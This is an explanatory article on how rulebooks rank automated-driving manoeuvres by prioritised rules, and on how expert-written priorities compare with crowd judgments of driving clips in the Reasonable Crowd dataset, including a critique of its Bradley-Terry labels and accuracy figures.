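# Learning rulebook priorities for automated driving from human judgments of driving clips

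## What is a rulebook, and what do its priorities decide?

A rulebook is a formal description of how an automated vehicle should drive. It consists of a set of rules, a way of scoring how badly a manoeuvre breaks each rule, and a ranking of the rules by priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by Aptiv. The company used rulebooks to specify how its own cars should behave. Researchers have since used them to plan a car's path, judge a drive afterwards, and search for situations where driving software fails.

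Two studies have also compared rulebooks with human judgments. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, collected people's choices between two videos of the same traffic situation and checked how often those choices matched the ranking from a rulebook written by specialists. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, compared the same choices with their own rulebook and also tried adjusting its priorities to fit them. Interpreting either result requires knowing exactly what a priority decides, and the definitions are less obvious than they first appear.

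### Why a list of rules is not enough

Suppose a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle on a narrow street. One rule requires it to stay in its lane, and another requires it to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. The car can't pass without breaking one of these rules, because leaving enough room would take it over the lane line. It could stop and wait, but the stationary vehicle may never move.

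A list of rules without priorities cannot settle this, because either way past the obstacle breaks one rule. A checker that only tests whether some path satisfies every rule will correctly report that none does, but that doesn't help the car choose a path. Censi and colleagues dropped the notion of infeasibility because sometimes every available outcome is bad and the vehicle still has to take the least bad one. Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, a news article on a later rulebook paper by three of the same researchers, similarly criticizes designs that sort requirements into "hard" and "soft", because they offer no guidance on what to do once a hard requirement becomes impossible to meet.

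So a usable specification also needs a measure of how badly a manoeuvre breaks each rule and a statement of which rules matter more.

### Rules and violation scores

Some vocabulary first. The ego vehicle is the automated vehicle whose driving is under judgment. A scenario is a map together with the other road users and their fixed movements, before anyone adds the ego vehicle's path. A clip is one way for the ego vehicle to drive through a scenario. (The papers call this a "realization"; "clip" fits better here because the people in the studies judged videos.)

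In the 2019 definition, a rule is a function *r* that gives every clip *x* a violation score *r(x)* of zero or more. Zero means the clip follows the rule, and a higher score means it breaks the rule more badly. There are no other requirements, so a rule can cover comfort or travel time as well as traffic law, and its score can come from a formula or from a model trained on data.

Most of the work in defining a rule is choosing its score. For a 45 km/h speed limit, Censi and colleagues start with a naive score of 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. This gives a car that must briefly exceed the limit no reason to slow down again. Their second score is the time the car spends above 45 km/h, and their third multiplies this time by the peak excess speed. The last two can rank clips differently even when the priorities stay the same. Suppose one clip spends ten seconds above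 the limit and peaks at 50 km/h, while another spends four seconds above it and peaks at 70 km/h. The second clip is better by time alone (4 against 10) but worse by time multiplied by peak excess speed (100 against 50).

For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This score favors braking even when a collision is unavoidable, because a slower impact scores lower, whereas a yes-or-no score would treat all unavoidable collisions alike.

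These scores come in different units, such as seconds, joules or metres, depending on the rule. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021), for example, gives a score of 1 m to a car that strays at most one metre into the next lane. The different units don't matter as long as the rules stay separate, because a rulebook compares speeding in one clip with speeding in another and never weighs seconds against joules.

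### The priority relation

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder on them. In a preorder, every rule ranks no higher than itself, and if A ranks no higher than B and B no higher than C, then A ranks no higher than C. Two rules can be ranked one above the other, ranked equally, or left unranked against each other. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. Staying in the drivable area and respecting lane direction might have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals might be incomparable, meaning that the rulebook does not rank them against each other.

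The papers use conflicting notation for this relation. Censi and colleagues draw an arrow from the less important rule to the more important one, and Helou and colleagues follow them. Chang and colleagues draw it the other way, and Xiao and colleagues use both directions in consecutive sentences. Inequality signs can also confuse, because in the 2019 paper "<" means "less important" between two rules but "better" between two clips. Below, A > B between rules means that A outranks B, any arrow points from the higher rule to the lower, and rankings of clips are written in words, best first.

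### Comparing two clips

Under the central definition in the 2019 paper, clip *x* is at least as good as clip *y* if every rule on which *x* scores worse is outranked by some rule on which *x* scores better. In symbols, for every rule *r* with *r(x)* > *r(y)* there must be a rule *r′* > *r* with *r′(x)* < *r′(y)*.

To apply it, list the rules on which *x* does worse than *y*. For each of them look higher up for a rule on which *x* does better. If even one loss has no such cover, *x* fails the test. Then swap the clips and repeat. There are four possible results:

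- *x* passes and *y* fails, so *x* is strictly better.
- *y* passes and *x* fails, so *y* is strictly better.
- Both pass, which makes the clips equivalent. Censi and colleagues prove that this happens only when the two have identical scores on every rule.
- Both fail, and the clips are incomparable.

They also prove that the comparison is transitive, so a rulebook can never rank *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. Suppose that *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*, but *x* does worse than *z* on some rule. Then *x* loses to *y* or *y* loses to *z* on that rule, and either loss needs a covering rule of higher priority. If *x* does not beat *z* on the covering rule, there must be another loss there, which needs a covering rule of still higher priority. The set of rules is finite, so this sequence must end, and it can only end at a rule on which *x* beats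 *z*.

When the ranking is a total order, with every rule strictly above or below every other, the comparison becomes lexicographic, like the ordering of words in a dictionary. It starts at the top rule and moves down until the two clips' scores differ. The rule where this happens is the decisive rule, and the clip with the lower score on it wins. Lower rules can't change the outcome, so even a tiny advantage on the decisive rule outweighs any disadvantage below it, which is a strong commitment that not everybody will like.

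### Four ways past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues work through the stationary-vehicle case with four candidate paths and four rules. A path scores 1 on blockage if the obstacle blocks it, 1 on lane keeping if it crosses the lane boundary, and 1 on clearance if it comes within a set distance of an obstacle. Its score on the fourth rule is its length. They score the first three rules as 0 or 1 only to keep the example simple.

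| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Path a stops behind the obstacle. Path b squeezes past it inside the lane. Paths c and d cross the line to leave room, and d takes a longer route.

Their first rulebook ranks blockage highest and length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and unranked against each other. Path b is better than a because it does better on blockage and worse only on length, which blockage outranks. Path d does worse than a on lane keeping and length, but it is also better than a because it does better on blockage, which outranks both. Paths c and d tie on everything except length, where c does better, so c is better than d.

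The remaining comparison is between b and c. Path b does worse on clearance, and the two paths tie on blockage, the only rule above clearance, so b has no advantage on a higher rule to make up for the loss. Path c does worse on lane keeping and also has no advantage on a higher rule to make up for it. The two paths are therefore incomparable, as are b and d for the same reason. The rulebook rules out waiting behind the obstacle and taking the needless detour, but it leaves open whether to squeeze past or cross the line. Censi and colleagues regard this as a virtue because they think a specification should leave the implementer free where its writers do not care.

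With one priority added, the order of the paths is b, c, d, a if lane keeping > clearance, and c, d, b, a if clearance > lane keeping. Path a is last and c is ahead of d in both orders, but the best path changes from b to c, so the car drives differently. When nuTonomy ran its planner with each priority, using a clearance score that grew as the gap shrank, the path stayed inside the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary when clearance did.

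In another test, they gave the planner false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead and creeping towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, with its braking capped so low that it could not stop in time. With one rule covering all collisions, scored by expected impact speed, the best path swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the swerve gave more distance for braking. They then split the rule in two and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. The best path now stayed in lane and hit the vehicle driving against the direction of traffic. This ranking leads to a harder impact so that the car is not at fault, and whether that is right is not a technical question.

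### A shorter procedure

Helou and colleagues cite the 2019 definition as their way of ranking clips, but they describe a shorter procedure. It compares the highest-priority rule that each clip breaks. The clip whose top broken rule has lower priority is better. If both clips break the same top rule, the clip with the smaller score on that rule is better. If the two top rules are incomparable, or if neither clip breaks any rule, the clips are incomparable.

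With a total order, the two methods never give opposite answers, but when clips tie on their highest broken rule, one method can pick a winner when the other doesn't. For paths c and d, that rule is lane keeping, and each has a score of 1. The shorter procedure ends there without a winner. Under the 2019 definition, the comparison moves on to lower-priority rules, and c wins on length. How much this matters in practice depends on how often two clips tie at a score above zero. Such ties should be uncommon when scores are measured in metres or joules, though two clips in which the ego vehicle hits the same car at the same speed would tie.

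A clip may have no single highest broken rule if the rulebook leaves some rules unranked. In the experts' rulebook that Helou and colleagues tested, clearance to vehicles on the left and clearance to vehicles on the right are two such rules, neither ranking above the other, and a clip can break both. The full definition does not require a single highest broken rule. If two clips differ only in their score for clearance on the right, the one with the worse score ranks lower.

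Whether two faultless clips are called "equivalent" or "incomparable" matters, even though the rulebook offers no preference in either case. Adding a priority can resolve an incomparable pair, but it can never separate two equivalent clips, because their scores are identical on every rule. Only a new rule or a new score can separate them.

Chang and colleagues use another measure when they search for failures in driving software. Each rule gets a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, and a clip's "error value" is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In their four-rule example, a clip with a collision and a right-clearance violation scores 8 + 1 = 9. Because the weights double, breaking one rule adds more to the error value than breaking all the rules below it. The error value doesn't measure severity, so a scrape and a high-speed crash count the same.

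### Refining a rulebook

Censi and colleagues imagine an incomplete base rulebook that holds everywhere, which each country or company then fills in. They allow three kinds of changes, all of which leave earlier decisions unchanged.

Adding a priority between two unranked rules is the safest change. Every loss that had a covering rule still has one, so all earlier preferences survive, and some incomparable clips become comparable, as in the obstacle example. Priorities can be added until the order is total. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) relies on the result that any rulebook can be refined into a totally ordered one without contradicting any of its preferences, and that whatever is best under the refined rulebook is unbeaten under the original.

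To trade off two rules of equal rank, the designer must merge them into one rule whose score rises whenever either original score rises, such as a sum with positive weights. Without merging, a clip must be no worse on both rules to count as at least as good, so b and c remain incomparable even if lane keeping and clearance have equal rank. Merging also preserves earlier preferences, but the formula now matters. In a nuTonomy test of a lane change near an intersection, the planned path changed with the weight on sharp turning in the merged score.

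Merging can also favour compromises that no strict ranking would choose. Suppose that b stays in lane but passes 50 cm too close, c crosses the line by 50 cm but leaves full room, and a fifth path crosses by 20 cm and passes 30 cm too close. The fifth path loses to b if the lane rule is ranked first, and to c if the clearance rule is. If the two distances are added, all three paths tie at 50. If their squares are added, the fifth path has the lowest total, at 1,300 against 2,500 for each of the others.

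The remaining operation adds a new rule below all the existing ones. This preserves every strict preference, because the rule that decided it still ranks above the new one. It can break ties, though, since two clips that were equivalent may differ on the new rule. Placing the new rule anywhere else can change strict preferences. A new rule at the top overrides all the older rules whenever two clips score differently on it. A new rule left unranked beside the others can remove an existing preference, because the clip that lost may score better on the new rule and no other rule outranks it.

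### Who sets the priorities

Censi and colleagues were firm that human safety goes at the top. They thought every other priority among rule groups (sets of similar rules that move up or down the order as a block) was open to discussion. They wanted priorities that concern safety and liability to come from national or even global regulation, after an informed public debate, rather than leaving the final decision to engineers. Manufacturers could treat the rest as implementation details.

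Slutsky, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, describes much the same division of labour in the Iowa State University article. The law might make "avoid harming humans or property" the top priority and leave "stay in your lane" and "stay away from the curb" unranked. Each company could then order those two as it liked, as long as both stayed below the top priority.

This leaves many priorities to decide. nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules, and the company estimated that fully covering the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups, as Censi and colleagues proposed, would leave 66 pairs of groups. A committee could at least discuss that many, but legislation seems unlikely to settle even those one by one.

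Priorities could also come from data. The 2019 paper allowed for this, and for learning settings such as the minimum distance from an obstacle, so that a car might adapt to local driving habits. Xiao and colleagues mention empirical studies and local data as ways to complete a partial rulebook. Censi and colleagues argue that learning from data is safe, even if someone feeds the system malicious data, as long as the safety rules rank highest, because nothing learned about the lower rules can override them. This does protect against accepting a collision for the sake of comfort. But it offers no protection in the many situations where no candidate path involves a collision and the learned priorities determine which path the car takes.

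The comparison rule also determines what a human choice can reveal about priorities. A choice between paths c and d gives no evidence about the ranking, because c does at least as well as d on every rule and wins under any order. A choice between b and c is more informative. If a person picks c, that slightly supports ranking clearance above lane keeping, assuming that the scores capture what the person saw and that no missing rule drove the choice. Helou and colleagues gathered choices of this kind in 2021, but they used them to test a ranking that experts had already written and left finding the best-fitting ranking to future work.

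## How was the Reasonable Crowd dataset made, and what do its labels measure?

In 2021 there was no public collection of people's preferences between driving clips, so Helou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving car company Motional, made one. They used a simulator because it can send the ego vehicle through the same dangerous situation in several ways, and researchers can then ask people which way was best. Researchers can also infer priorities from recordings of people driving. These recordings are more realistic, but they rarely contain dangerous situations, and each one shows only the path the driver took.

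The dataset has 92 scenarios and 576 clips, or about six clips per scenario. Sixty-five annotators compared 1,682 pairs of clips, with both clips in a pair from the same scenario. They gave 40,560 judgments, an average of about 24 per pair and 624 per annotator.

### Building the clips

The scenarios take place on two simulated maps, an urban one with four-way intersections and a small suburban one. The team built some scenarios by hand. For more variety, they also generated many candidate scenarios and clips with an in-house traffic simulator and picked some of those by hand. They wanted situations that would bring out trade-offs between driving rules. They also wanted some pairs to be harder to judge than others, because a vehicle will sometimes have to choose between imperfect paths. They used an old version of the company's 3D driving simulator to turn the clips into videos.

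The clips are therefore a deliberately unrepresentative sample of ordinary driving. In an average clip, the ego vehicle breaks four of the 14 rules that Motional's experts wrote, and only about 4% of clips break none. Most violations involve driving too close to other vehicles or leaving the lane. Collisions are much less common, though around 14% of the pairs include one. Helou and colleagues warn that the clips do not represent safe automated driving, and they use them only to evaluate rules and models. So if a rulebook matches 80% of the crowd's choices here, we can't assume it would agree with people as often about a normal drive.

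The number of violations also makes each vote harder to interpret. When both clips break about four rules, they will often differ on several, so a vote for one clip doesn't show which rule mattered, and the annotators gave no reasons. Helou and colleagues recommend that future annotators comment on each choice, mainly to improve annotation quality, but the comments would also help identify which rules mattered.

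### Who voted, and on what

The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. To qualify, they needed more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rating of at least 97%, and more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. The team checked driving experience with a questionnaire about transport habits. Annotators also had to pass a test using pairs that were easy to compare.

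Each annotator watched two videos of the ego vehicle driving through the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. Legality, safety and what the annotator would want as a passenger could all affect the choice, but "reasonable" doesn't mean the same as any of them. This broad criterion suits rulebooks, whose rules can come from traffic law, local culture or consumer expectations. But a vote for a clip in which the vehicle crosses a lane line isn't evidence that the annotator thinks the crossing was legal.

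The filters also affect whose idea of "reasonable" the dataset measures. The annotators are experienced North American drivers with a long record of paid online tasks, and drivers in Singapore or Germany might choose differently. The test presumably removed careless people, but it would also have removed anyone with unusual opinions about the "easy" pairs, so agreement in the dataset is probably a bit higher than among drivers in general. Only 65 people cast the 40,560 votes, so one person who strongly dislikes cars that cross lane lines could have influenced hundreds of pairs.

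Helou and colleagues count the votes for each clip in a pair, with no separate count for people who thought the two were equally good. *DriveJudge* (2026), a later paper on evaluating automated driving, criticizes forced choices between equally reasonable paths for adding noise, and its dataset excludes such pairs. Helou and colleagues deliberately kept close pairs and measured how much annotators disagreed about each one.

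### Measuring agreement

The measure is inter-annotator agreement. If *n₁* annotators prefer the first clip and *n₂* prefer the second, the agreement is

*a* = |*n₁* − *n₂*| / (*n₁* + *n₂*)

Agreement is 0 when the vote splits evenly and 1 when it is unanimous. In the pair that Helou and colleagues use to illustrate their annotation tool, 10 of 14 annotators chose the same clip, so the agreement is (10 − 4) / 14, or about 0.43, even though 71% of the annotators chose the winning clip. The winning clip's share of the vote equals the agreement plus 1, divided by 2. The table below gives this share for the five agreement bands that Helou and colleagues use.

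| Agreement | Winning clip's share of votes | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% | 180 | 11% |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | Above 60%, up to 70% | 146 | 9% |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | Above 70%, up to 80% | 325 | 19% |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | Above 80%, up to 90% | 268 | 16% |
| Above 0.8, up to 1 | Above 90% | 763 | 45% |

For nearly half the pairs, more than nine in ten annotators made the same choice. A model of driving behaviour can do fairly well on this dataset by getting those pairs right and guessing on many of the others. In 326 pairs, about a fifth of the total, the winner got at most 70% of the votes.

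Some of the agreement in the middle bands could be chance. If 14 annotators had no preference and flipped coins, their agreement would average 0.21 and would be above the lowest band 42% of the time. They would split 10 to 4 or more unevenly about 18% of the time. A 24 to 10 vote has almost the same agreement (0.41) as a 10 to 4 vote, but coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The number of votes varies between pairs (the examples that Helou and colleagues show have 14, 20 or 34), so two pairs in the same band can provide quite different amounts of evidence.

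Low agreement can also have different causes. The annotators may all have found the two clips hard to tell apart, or half may firmly believe that a car should stay in its lane while the other half firmly believe that it should leave more room. The formula gives 0 in both cases, but the difference matters when choosing priorities. Either order would do in the first case, while any order will displease half the public in the second.

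### From votes to crowd labels

To test a rulebook, Helou and colleagues needed a crowd label for each pair of clips, meaning the single clip counted as preferred. They chose it with the Bradley-Terry model (1952), a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking, rather than by taking the clip with more votes.

The model gives every clip a positive score *s*. The probability that an annotator prefers clip *i* to clip *j* is

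*sᵢ* / (*sᵢ* + *sⱼ*)

A clip with a score of 3 should therefore get three-quarters of the votes against a clip with a score of 1. Fitting the model finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. The crowd label for a pair is the clip with the higher score. Annotators never compared clips from different scenarios, so scores can only be compared within a scenario.

The model assumes that comparisons are independent, as *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) explains. That can't be exactly right when the same 65 people vote repeatedly. A more important assumption for the labels is that a single number per clip is enough to describe how it compares with all the others.

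The fitted scores depend only on how many votes each pair of clips received and how many wins each clip had in total, not on which opponents it beat. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes the number of wins as a "sufficient statistic" for the model. If every pair receives the same number of votes, ranking the clips by score is the same as ranking them by total wins, a result that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes as familiar.

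An invented example shows how this can affect a label. Suppose a scenario has three clips, A, B and C, and ten annotators vote on each pair. The last column shows the votes the fitted model would predict.

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes expected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 to 4 | 4.3 to 5.7 |
| B against C | 9 to 1 | 7.3 to 2.7 |
| A against C | 5 to 5 | 6.7 to 3.3 |

A has 11 wins, B has 13 and C has 6. If C's score is set at 1, the best-fitting scores are about 2.0 for A and 2.7 for B. The model therefore ranks B above A, although six of the ten annotators who compared them directly preferred A. A rulebook that agrees with that majority would count as wrong on this pair. The model also ranks A above C, although annotators split evenly on that pair.

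The label for A and B also depends on whether the scenario includes C. Without C, A would have won by 6 to 4. So the crowd label reflects both how people judge the two clips in the pair and which other clips the researchers included.

This isn't necessarily a flaw. A 6 to 4 vote is very weak evidence, since ten fair coin flips split at least that unevenly about three-quarters of the time. If reasonableness really is a single scale and the votes are noisy measurements of it, then B's strong result against C is useful information about B.

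The Bradley-Terry method also guarantees that the labels never form a cycle. With majority votes, A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A. No rulebook could match all three results, because rulebook rankings are transitive under the 2019 definition. Bradley-Terry labels therefore avoid penalizing rulebooks for cycles they can't reproduce, but I don't think this is a neutral choice for testing rulebooks.

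If people's votes formed a cycle, preferring clip A to B, B to C, and C to A, that would be evidence that no rulebook can fully describe their judgments, but the model removes any such cycles before the test begins.

Labels are most likely to contradict the direct vote where that vote was close, as in the 180 pairs in the lowest band. A label can also contradict a larger majority, but only with a more unusual set of votes. If A beats B by 8 to 2, B beats C by 10 to 0, and C beats A by 7 to 3, then B ranks above A because it has 12 wins in total and A has 11. These votes are unusual because the three majorities form a circle. Helou and colleagues do not report how many of their labels contradict the direct vote.

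In the real data, unlike the example, some pairs received more votes than others. A plain count of wins could therefore favor a clip just because it appears in pairs with many votes. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this. If a clip wins every vote, the model has no best finite score for it, because raising the score always improves the fit. This matters little for the labels, because they use only the order of the scores and such a clip always comes first.

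Turning scores into labels also discards information about how strongly the annotators agreed. A pair that split them almost evenly counts as much toward accuracy as a pair on which they all agreed, so Helou and colleagues also report accuracy separately for each agreement band.

### What is public

Helou and colleagues released the dataset on GitHub. Chang and colleagues reused it for their own rulebook and reproduce a few of its entries. One scenario, U10, has clips labelled from a to k. For each ordered pair of clips, the dataset records how many annotators preferred the first to the second. For example, eight annotators preferred clip a to clip b, and two preferred b to a.

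Anyone can use these counts to check the labels by replacing the Bradley-Terry labels with simple majorities, seeing how many change, and testing a rulebook against both sets. Chang and colleagues kept the Bradley-Terry method, which makes their results easier to compare with the 2021 results, but any distortions it introduces affect both studies.

The dataset doesn't appear to have grown. Helou and colleagues reported 92 scenarios in a July 2021 summary on Motional's website, and Chang and colleagues reported the same number in 2026.

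### What the annotators could not see

Helou and colleagues acknowledge that individual annotations can be noisy, but they expect this to have little effect because each label combines many votes. Combining votes reduces the effect of random slips, such as clicking on the wrong video, but doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators make.

Collisions are the most worrying case because the videos do not always show clearly whether the ego vehicle hit something. Helou and colleagues say that this lowered the quality of the annotations. Having more people watch the same videos wouldn't fix the problem. About 14% of the pairs, or roughly 235, include a collision. If the ego vehicle scrapes a parked car in one video and most annotators don't notice, the crowd label may favour that video, and a rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions near the top will then be counted as wrong.

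Speed and comfort are also hard to judge from a simulation. An annotator can see a car cross a lane line, but it's much harder to see that a car is doing 55 km/h where the limit is 45, and an annotator can't feel hard braking. If the votes show little concern about speeding, people may think it matters less than staying in lane, or they may not have noticed it. Fitting priorities to these votes could therefore rank the speed rule lower just because annotators missed the speeding. Chang and colleagues left progress and passenger comfort out of their comparison because of the dataset's limitations.

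The other road users in the videos follow fixed paths and never react to the ego vehicle. On a real road, a driver who sees a car pulling out will usually brake or swerve, and an onlooker can see from that reaction that the car should have waited. In the videos, the same bad decision leads either to a collision or to no visible consequence. This is a particular problem for the experts' rule about yielding, because the rule covers cases where a vehicle with the right of way has to change course when the ego vehicle doesn't yield, and a vehicle on a fixed path can't do that.

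The dataset leaves out many common situations. The weather is always sunny, and there are no traffic lights, stop signs or reversing cars. There are also no bicycles or other personal mobility devices, so the votes about vulnerable road users cover only pedestrians. A rulebook could match every label in the dataset and still have the wrong priorities for situations that involve cyclists, traffic lights or rain.

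## How well do expert-written priorities predict the crowd's choices?

Specialists wrote the 2021 rulebook without access to the Reasonable Crowd dataset, so comparing it with the crowd labels tests priorities that were not fitted to the data. Helou and colleagues used the rulebook to explore how preference data could help assess and improve a rulebook, and did not present it as the correct way to drive. It agreed with the crowd label on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

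### The experts' ranking

The rulebook has 14 rules, listed here from highest to lowest priority. The last column gives the exceptions, which are pairs of rules the experts did not rank against each other.

| | Rule | How the car breaks it | Unranked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid collisions with vulnerable road users | Hitting one (harder impacts score higher) | |
| 2 | Avoid collisions with vehicles | Hitting one (harder impacts score higher) | |
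| 3 | Stay in the drivable area | Leaving the road, for example onto a sidewalk | |
| 4 | Keep clear of pedestrians off the road | Passing too close | 5 |
| 5 | Keep clear of pedestrians on the road | Passing too close | 4 |
| 6 | Acknowledge vulnerable road users in the car's path | Not slowing down enough | |
| 7 | Yield to vehicles | Making a vehicle with the right of way change course | |
| 8 | Drive on the correct side of the road | Driving against the direction of traffic | |
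| 9 | Keep clear of parked cars | Driving too close | |
| 10 | Keep clear of vehicles on the right | Driving too close | 11 |
| 11 | Keep clear of vehicles on the left | Driving too close | 10 |
| 12 | Keep clear of vehicles in front | Driving too close | 13 and 14 |
| 13 | Keep to the speed limit | Driving too fast | 12 |
| 14 | Stay in lane | Crossing a lane boundary, even legally | 12 |

Rule 6 is about how safe other people feel. A car that heads towards a pedestrian without slowing can break this rule even if it never comes too close. For rules 4 and 5, the required distance grows with the car's speed.

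Suppose the stationary vehicle on the narrow street is parked. Under this ranking, the car should cross the lane line if the line separates two lanes going the same way, because rule 9 outranks rule 14. If the line separates the car from oncoming traffic, the car should squeeze past inside its lane, because rule 8 outranks rule 9. However, none of the 14 rules concerns progress, so stopping at a proper distance and waiting forever would break no rules and would rank above both options.

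### The test

The rulebook left 118 of the 1,682 pairs (7%) unranked. In most of these, the highest-priority rules that the two clips broke were left and right clearance. In the others, neither clip broke any rule.

The annotators sometimes distinguished between left and right, though the experts may have been indifferent. In one unranked pair, 11 of 14 annotators chose the clip with the worse violation on the right over the clip with the worse violation on the left.

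The 78.9% accuracy covers only the 1,564 pairs that the rulebook ranked, of which it got about 1,234 right. Counting the unranked pairs as errors would lower the accuracy to 73.4%, and deciding them by coin flip would lower it to about 76.9%.

For the pairs that the experts' priorities left unranked, Helou and colleagues used a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the differences between the clips' violation scores. They trained the tree on the crowd labels and limited it to four levels so that people could still follow it. The priorities and the tree together scored 78.4%, which implies that the tree got roughly 70% of the unranked pairs right. The experts' priorities, left unchanged, decided 93% of the pairs, and the tree decided the rest.

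They also trained several models to predict the choice for every pair. Logistic regression multiplies each difference in violation score by a fitted weight and adds the results, so a large advantage on one rule can make up for a disadvantage on another. A random forest takes a majority vote among many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret. These models used the same 14 violation scores as the rulebook, so any advantage over it comes from combining the scores differently.

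| Model | Source of its judgments | Accuracy | Annotators who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook, ranked pairs only | Experts | 78.9% | |
| Rulebook with decision tree | Experts, with a fitted model for the gaps | 78.4 ± 2.8% | 75.8% |
| Logistic regression | Fitted | 79.1 ± 2.5% | 70.5% |
| Decision tree alone | Fitted | 76.4 ± 3.5% | 76.5% |
| Random forest | Fitted | 82.3 ± 2.4% | 61.4% |

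To test models on data they hadn't seen, Helou and colleagues split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had been the test set. They used further splits within the training data to choose settings such as the depth of the trees. They repeated the whole procedure ten times with new splits.

Each scenario appeared in only one of the five parts. A scenario has about 18 pairs on average, and the same clip can appear in several of them. If a scenario's pairs were split between the training and test data, a model could learn that a particular clip usually loses and use that to predict its other losses. Keeping each scenario's pairs together prevents this and tests whether a model works in scenarios it wasn't trained on.

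Each test part contains only about 18 scenarios, so accuracy depends noticeably on which ones it includes. The 0.7-percentage-point gap between logistic regression and the rulebook with its tree is much smaller than the spread of either. The random forest's 3.9-point lead is larger than either spread, so it is more likely to be real. Comparing the two models part by part would be a better check, since some scenarios are harder for every model.

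The experts wrote their ranking without the data, so it is impressive that it did about as well as logistic regression trained on four-fifths of the data. But not all of its accuracy comes from the order of the rules. Some pairs, like paths c and d in the obstacle example, have the same winner under every order, so they test the rules and their scores but not the priorities. Running the same 14 rules in random orders would show how much of the 78.9% comes from the experts' order.

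The test also checks some priorities far more than others, because the clips contain few collisions or close passes of pedestrians. The order of rules 1 and 2, for instance, matters only when one clip is worse for hitting people and the other is worse for hitting vehicles. Overall accuracy would barely change if the experts had reversed those two rules, even though most people would consider that a terrible mistake.

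### Does human disagreement explain the errors?

Helou and colleagues also compared each annotator's choices with the crowd labels. Among annotators who judged at least ten different pairs, the median agreement was 84.1%. The last column of the table above shows the share of these annotators who agreed with the crowd more often than each model did on the pairs they had judged. About three-quarters of them beat the rulebook with its tree.

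Chang and colleagues cite the 84% figure when they discuss their own rulebook, which disagrees with the crowd on about a fifth of the pairs. They attribute a significant part of this disagreement to variability in human judgment.

However, a rulebook could score above 84%. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first clip in every pair. The average annotator will then agree with the majority 70% of the time, but a model that has learned what most people prefer can match the majority every time. Disagreement among annotators excuses a rulebook's errors only where the vote was so close that the label could easily have gone the other way.

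The 2021 results let us check how many errors are of this kind. In the table below, each error count is the band's error rate multiplied by its number of pairs.

| Winning clip's share of votes | Pairs | Rulebook with tree: accuracy | Errors | Random forest: accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 180 | 57.4% | 77 | 60.9% | 70 |
| Above 60%, up to 70% | 146 | 66.2% | 49 | 65.2% | 51 |
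| Above 70%, up to 80% | 325 | 72.4% | 90 | 75.7% | 79 |
| Above 80%, up to 90% | 268 | 75.4% | 66 | 82.7% | 46 |
| Above 90% | 763 | 86.8% | 101 | 93.3% | 51 |

The rulebook's errors add up to about 382. (The overall accuracy of 78.4% implies about 363, and the difference is probably because the published accuracies are averages over many test sets.) About a third of the errors are in the first two bands, where the winning clip got at most 70% of the votes. Disagreement among annotators is a reasonable explanation for many of those. But 101 errors, roughly a quarter, are on pairs where more than 90% of annotators chose the same clip.

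Dropping the 326 pairs in the first two bands raises accuracy only from about 77% to 81%. If close votes were the main problem, accuracy on the remaining pairs would be very high. So disagreement accounts for perhaps a third of the errors, and most of the gap needs another explanation. This breakdown is for the 2021 rulebook. The errors of Chang and colleagues' rulebook could be distributed differently, but the 84% figure alone doesn't show that they are.

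The random forest makes about 85 fewer errors than the rulebook with its tree. Around 50 of the 85 are in the top agreement band and another 20 are in the band below it, so the forest gains most of its advantage on pairs where people largely agree. It does no better than the rulebook on pairs where the winner got 60% to 70% of the votes.

The fitted models' confidence also helps identify which predictions to doubt. Helou and colleagues found that it correlated with agreement among annotators, at 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest, even though the training labels recorded only which clip won. A rulebook ranks clips without a confidence level, so its ranking doesn't show whether two clips differed by a centimetre on the decisive rule or one of them hit a pedestrian.

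### What particular pairs reveal

In one pair of clips that Helou and colleagues describe, the ego vehicle hits a vehicle in the first clip and a pedestrian in the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 chose the first clip. The rulebook also ranks it higher, because only the second breaks its top rule. Logistic regression and the random forest both predicted that annotators would choose the second.

The fitted models can make this mistake because their training gives pedestrian collisions no special weight. They are fitted to reproduce as many labels as possible, and few pairs involve a collision. Helou and colleagues note that giving those pairs more weight in training might help. It wouldn't guarantee, as the rulebook does, that a clip with a collision always ranks below a clip without one.

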